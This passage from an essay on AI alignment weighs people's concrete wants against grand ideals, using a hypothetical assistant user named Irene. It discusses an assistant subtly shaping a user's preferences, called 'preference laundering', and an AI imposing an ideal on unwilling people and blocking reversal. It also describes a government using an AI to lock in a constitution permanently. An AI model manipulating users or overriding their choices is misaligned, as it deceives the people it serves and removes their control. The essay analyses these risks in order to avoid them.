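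Something similar can happen without any AI. *Constructive Alignment* describes experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Khambatta and colleagues partly avoided this problem by assigning articles at random and comparing the groups, since a general tendency to like whatever one has just read would affect both groups, but there is no comparison group when a single user approves of something.

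An AI that talks to someone every day could have a much larger effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Irene may ask about quiet flats twenty times because she cares a lot about quiet, or because her assistant keeps mentioning it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it *preference laundering* when a system gradually builds its own objectives into a person's preferences and then appears to serve that person's wishes.

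*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* showed that this can happen without anyone intending it. Common training methods can also reward an AI for locking a person's preferences in place.

### Checking how someone came to approve

Since approval alone isn't enough, several proposals consider how a person came to approve. According to *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), someone who has gradually handed her judgement over to an AI may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. The paper recommends asking whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

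In Irene's case, someone could check whether the assistant showed her flats it didn't favour and what it did when she said no. It is harder to check whether her reasons are her own. She got her view of communes from friends at nineteen, and people get most of their opinions from someone, so excluding every reason that another person suggested would leave her with few. But if accepting a reason is enough to make it hers, then any reason the assistant persuades her to accept also counts as her own.

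*Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses a view of manipulation as hidden influence that people can't endorse on reflection. This suggests describing the influence to Irene and asking whether she accepts it. She might be happy for an assistant to remind her about meetings she had planned to attend, but angry to learn that it described every meeting as dull. Her answer is still an endorsement, and a system that had thoroughly shaped her might also have shaped her attitude to its methods. But manipulation that depends on secrecy is harder to defend once somebody has described it.

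*Constructive Alignment* requires changes in a person's values to be coherent, to be based on accurate beliefs, to be endorsed by her on reflection, and to leave her more capable of acting. It also calls for bounds on manipulation, so her final approval can't excuse everything that led to it. This seems better than any single test, although someone still has to decide where ordinary persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

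These safeguards are easier to apply if an AI treats approval and regret differently. Training a system to please Irene encourages it to produce approval rather than regret, so if she regrets its advice, that is fairly strong evidence that something went wrong, although the advice might still have been reasonable. If she approves, she may have got what she values, adapted to what she got, or never discovered a mistake. The AI could learn more by asking her at several times and comparing her answers with those of people who received different advice.

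### From articles to societies

The ideals in these studies concern what to read, how hard to work and what to eat. They resemble Irene's wish to stop looking at her phone while her son is talking. The results give some support for an assistant that helps her put the phone down, but very little evidence about whether she would be glad that it had helped to abolish money. Kim and colleagues' study comes closest to covering a social ideal, because its participants thought about what a shared news feed should promote, but each feed was still a selection of posts for one imaginary user.

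Testing a society this way would be much harder. People who hated living in a commune would tend to leave, so a survey of its members after twenty years would mostly reach those who liked it. Their children would have grown up with its values and might find private kitchens as strange as Irene's neighbour finds shared ones. Nobody could ask the same people how they would have judged the society if they had grown up in a different one. Irene's approval also wouldn't be enough, because her neighbours would have to live there too. Volunteers could try communal living in a few buildings, as long as someone also asked the people who moved out.

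## Whether both can be satisfied, and which mistake costs more

An AI that can't tell whether Irene's ideals or her wants are the better guide may not have to choose between them. If her wants require only a small part of the available resources, it can meet them and use the rest to pursue her ideals.

### Dividing the resources

Most people in the surveys of ideal wealth named a limited sum, so many wants are probably satiable. Suppose that a share x of all resources satisfies people's concrete wants to the degree

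S(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

Here 0 means no satisfaction, 1 means complete satisfaction, and a larger k means people need a larger share to reach the same level. Suppose k is 1 percent and a grand ideal gains value in proportion to the share that is left.

| Share for concrete wants | Satisfaction of the wants | Achievement of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.2% | 99% |
| 2% | 86.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 95% |
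| 10% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Giving people's modest wants a 5 percent share satisfies them almost fully and leaves 95 percent for the ideal. Doubling that share would take another five points from the ideal and increase satisfaction of the wants by less than one point.

The AI also doesn't need to know exactly how much weight the ideal and the wants each deserve. If it weights them equally and maximises the total, it gives the wants 4.6 percent of resources, which satisfies them to 99 percent. If it weights the ideal ten times as heavily, the wants are still 90 percent satisfied. But if it weights the ideal 100 times as heavily or more, it gives the wants nothing. So an AI convinced that an ideal matters overwhelmingly would still sacrifice Irene's flat, unless people's wants were guaranteed a share of resources whatever the weighting.

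How well this works depends on how much there is to divide. If people's wants take a fixed amount, a world a hundred times richer has a k of 0.01 percent, and a share of 0.05 percent gives the same 99.3 percent satisfaction. Today, Irene's pay barely lasts the month, so she can't give 95 percent of it to a housing movement. Wealth also can't buy more of everything she wants, such as a longer childhood for her son, though it could shorten her working week.

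In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the same reasoning to conscious machines that could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. They consider giving the machines 99.99 percent of all resources and people 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would rate this split about 99.99 percent as good as giving the machines everything. Ordinary people might rate it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because the machines could make the world many orders of magnitude richer.

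Keeping the bargain is the harder problem. The digital minds could soon outnumber people and, under ordinary democratic principles, vote to change who owns what. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of minds that want to uphold the agreement, but they also ask whether it is acceptable to secure someone's consent by designing their preferences.

Groups of people could make similar bargains. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Better Futures* essay series for Forethought, gives an example in which most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for.

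Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with rival values may do better on average by compromising than by trying to take everything. With k at 1 percent, a guaranteed half share of resources satisfies people's wants almost completely, while an even chance of getting everything or nothing satisfies them only half as well on average. A group whose ideal gains value in direct proportion to resources would do equally well on average either way, so it benefits only if the compromise saves resources that fighting would use up or lets the two sides trade.

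But what people don't need for themselves won't automatically go to their ideals. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent. Some may be saving to give later, and others may want more for themselves, such as a longer life or a bigger company.

### Conflicts that division can't settle

Dividing the city works only if each person cares mainly about her own share. Irene's ideal may be that nobody anywhere should charge another person for a home. If her neighbour wants to rent out his spare room, no division of the city satisfies them both, and adding more cities would not help. A district of communes would satisfy her only if she wanted to live in a commune rather than to abolish rent.

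Trade can sometimes reduce a conflict like this. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Irene's movement could pay landlords to sell to their tenants, though it couldn't buy out a landlord who refuses on principle. A majority could also ban communes it has little reason to dislike, which would be a great loss to the people who want them, with almost no benefit to everyone else.

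Another difficulty is that wants for rank can't all be met. If forty households each want the best flat in the building, thirty-nine will be disappointed however good the flats become. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in relative status "structurally scarce". A society can create more things to be best at, so that one tenant has the finest balcony and another leads the choir. That helps people who want to excel at something, but not those who want to be above everyone else.

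People with rival ideals can also each want all the available resources. If ten groups each want to fill the universe with something the other nine consider worthless, an equal division gives each group only 10 percent of what it wants. Similar ideals may be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who value worship above all but worship different gods. Each could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

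Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. In Irene's building, a tenants' vote on quiet hours might serve both her ideal and her sleep. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who would each rather spend their resources on simulations of themselves, but who also value a shared good a thousandth as much per unit. If everyone contributes to the shared good, each person gets a million times as much of it, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. This works only if the groups have some good that they all value.

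Bargaining can also make things worse. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he may think the world would have been better without her. Even if people carry out few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of what they gain from trade, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

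### Would a merely pleasant future miss most of what matters?

Suppose everyone gets the quiet flat, good health and plenty of time, and nobody does anything much with the remaining 95 percent. The *Better Futures* series calls its answer "no easy eutopia": only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. Roughly, the argument is:

1. How good a future is depends on many difficult questions, such as which experiences are best, how many happy lives to create and how to treat digital minds.
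2. A wrong answer to even one of them could lose most of the possible value.
3. People who pursue their own wants have little reason to get all the answers right. They might, for example, create digital servants with poor lives because the servants are useful.
4. So a world that only satisfies people's wants would probably fall far short of the best one, even if it were much better than ours.

MacAskill's changing estimates show how uncertain this is. He once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 percent, partly because people with different values might trade.

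The second premise is the most doubtful. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well, a contented civilisation in one galaxy misses almost all the value it could have. If value levels off, as satisfaction does in the formula above, the same civilisation may already have most of it. Even achieving only a small fraction doesn't make Irene's evenings with her son any worse. A reply in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but it wouldn't be barren or hollow.

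The argument also gives little support to anybody's professed ideal, because if the target is so narrow that ordinary wants will miss it, an ideal Irene picked up at nineteen will probably miss it too.

### What each mistake would cost

Since division can't settle every conflict, an AI will sometimes have to risk being wrong. The argument that following modest wants could be a terrible mistake runs as follows:

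1. Some larger ideal is right, and far more depends on it than on people's everyday wants.
2. An AI that follows those wants ignores the ideal when it helps to allocate resources or set up institutions.
3. Later, people can't change these decisions, or no longer want to.
4. So they permanently lose most of what the ideal would have achieved.

If the third premise is false, the mistake only causes a delay. For a civilisation that could last a billion years, a century is one ten-millionth of the time available. If waiting that long improved the chance of choosing well by one in a million, the gain would be about ten times the loss.

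That calculation leaves out the people who have to wait. Abolition did not help an enslaved person in 1800 who died before it came. Even if a society can make up for a delay, the harm to the people living through it may be permanent, so the AI shouldn't treat a wrong as harmless just because somebody can end it later.

The opposite argument concerns an AI that follows a grand ideal:

1. The ideal is mistaken, or it suits only some people.
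2. It covers everyone, so the AI imposes it on people who would have refused.
3. They can't leave, and nobody can dismantle the new arrangement when it goes wrong.
4. So everyone has to live with the mistake for as long as the arrangement lasts.

History gives some support to the first premise. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that writers since Plato have described perfect societies that later generations found dystopian, and that our own visions would probably look no better to our descendants. But abolishing slavery was also a grand ideal, so the poor record of complete designs for society doesn't discredit every large reform.

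The third premise is more likely to hold for some ideals than for others. Irene could leave a volunteer commune whenever she wanted. A world without money would last only if somebody stopped people from trading, and an AI given that job would have a reason to prevent them from bringing money back. Even if people restored it after ten years, they would still have lost that time.

To compare the two mistakes, let p be the chance that the ideal is right. M is the loss if it is right and people never follow it, and H is the harm if it is wrong and they can never escape it. Let r and q be the chances that ignoring and imposing the ideal, respectively, turn out to be permanent. Leaving aside temporary losses, the expected costs are

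Ignoring the ideal: p · M · r

Imposing the ideal: (1 − p) · H · q

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that communes are best for everyone, and sets M at 1,000 and H at 100. If either decision would be permanent, the expected loss is 100 from ignoring the ideal and 90 from imposing it, so the AI should impose communes even though it thinks they are probably a mistake. If people have a 90 percent chance of being able to reverse the decision to ignore the ideal, the expected loss from ignoring it falls to 10. The argument for imposing the ideal therefore depends on the present arrangement being hard to change and on the stakes being very high.

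It also depends on where the 1,000 came from. Irene's libertarian neighbour can claim that 2,000 is at stake in his ideal, and a prophet can claim a million. An AI that accepted such numbers without question would obey whoever claimed the largest stakes. A small trial is a much better way to act on a 10 percent chance, because it makes q small and may also show whether p should be higher.

### Keeping the larger choices open

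Several proposals try to avoid both mistakes by postponing the largest decisions. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted an AI's initial design to avoid irreversible steps, and warned that it is often easier to add a rule for society later than to remove one.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be before committing to one. MacAskill now treats this as one form of *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which a society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought compares viatopia to educating a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do.

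MacAskill contrasts viatopia with the philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. An AI that served only concrete wants would work in much the same way. MacAskill objects to piecemeal engineering because people will face many huge problems at once and will need some way to decide which to prioritize, for example when choosing whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

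Following everyday wants and preparing for a long reflection often require the same things, including material abundance, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are "satisficers", who are content once their main needs and desires are met, so advanced AI could keep them satisfied while humanity moves towards deeper reflection. But comfortable people may see no need to reflect, and if contentment stops them from objecting, they also aren't taking much part in the decision.

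Reflection might not produce agreement. Forethought compares people today to two walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same starting point and are still close together, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. People may also reject what their wiser selves conclude. Someone buying a birthday present may suspect that after years of ethical thought they would conclude they should spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. A long reflection therefore needs a rule for what happens if people still disagree at the end.

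The AI could act on an ideal only where people agree, as CEV would. If it also counts how strongly people hold their wishes, this rule can protect those who have no vote. Arbital suggests that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty could be enough to protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide everything else. But an AI that waits for people's actual wishes to agree leaves existing arrangements in place, which in 1800 would have included slavery.

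### When the default becomes permanent

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that a temporary arrangement may never end. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train a very capable AI to understand and enforce the constitution, give the AI control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. As later versions of the AI learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

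Leaders wouldn't need this ability at the start. If they could hold power for ten years, they might use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could happen with modest aims too, if the world agreed on a few minimal moral rules and those gradually led to stricter ones.

Even a simple division of resources could last indefinitely if groups can easily defend the star systems they hold. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and "finders keepers" would favour whoever had the most power. People who at first asked only for a comfortable life might find nothing left for ideals they formed later.

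MacAskill doesn't think all of this is certain. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, which would leave much undecided. But an AI that follows people's wants can't assume those people will still be able to make their larger choices later, so it should prefer arrangements that expire. Irene's assistant could recommend a one-year lease in a district she doesn't know, and a government could lease out star systems for a fixed term instead of selling them.

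Someone has to make sure the leases end. A long reflection also needs an institution strong enough to stop any group from imposing its utopia early, and that institution might keep deciding that humanity needs more time to think. Setting an end date in advance would help only if someone else could enforce it.
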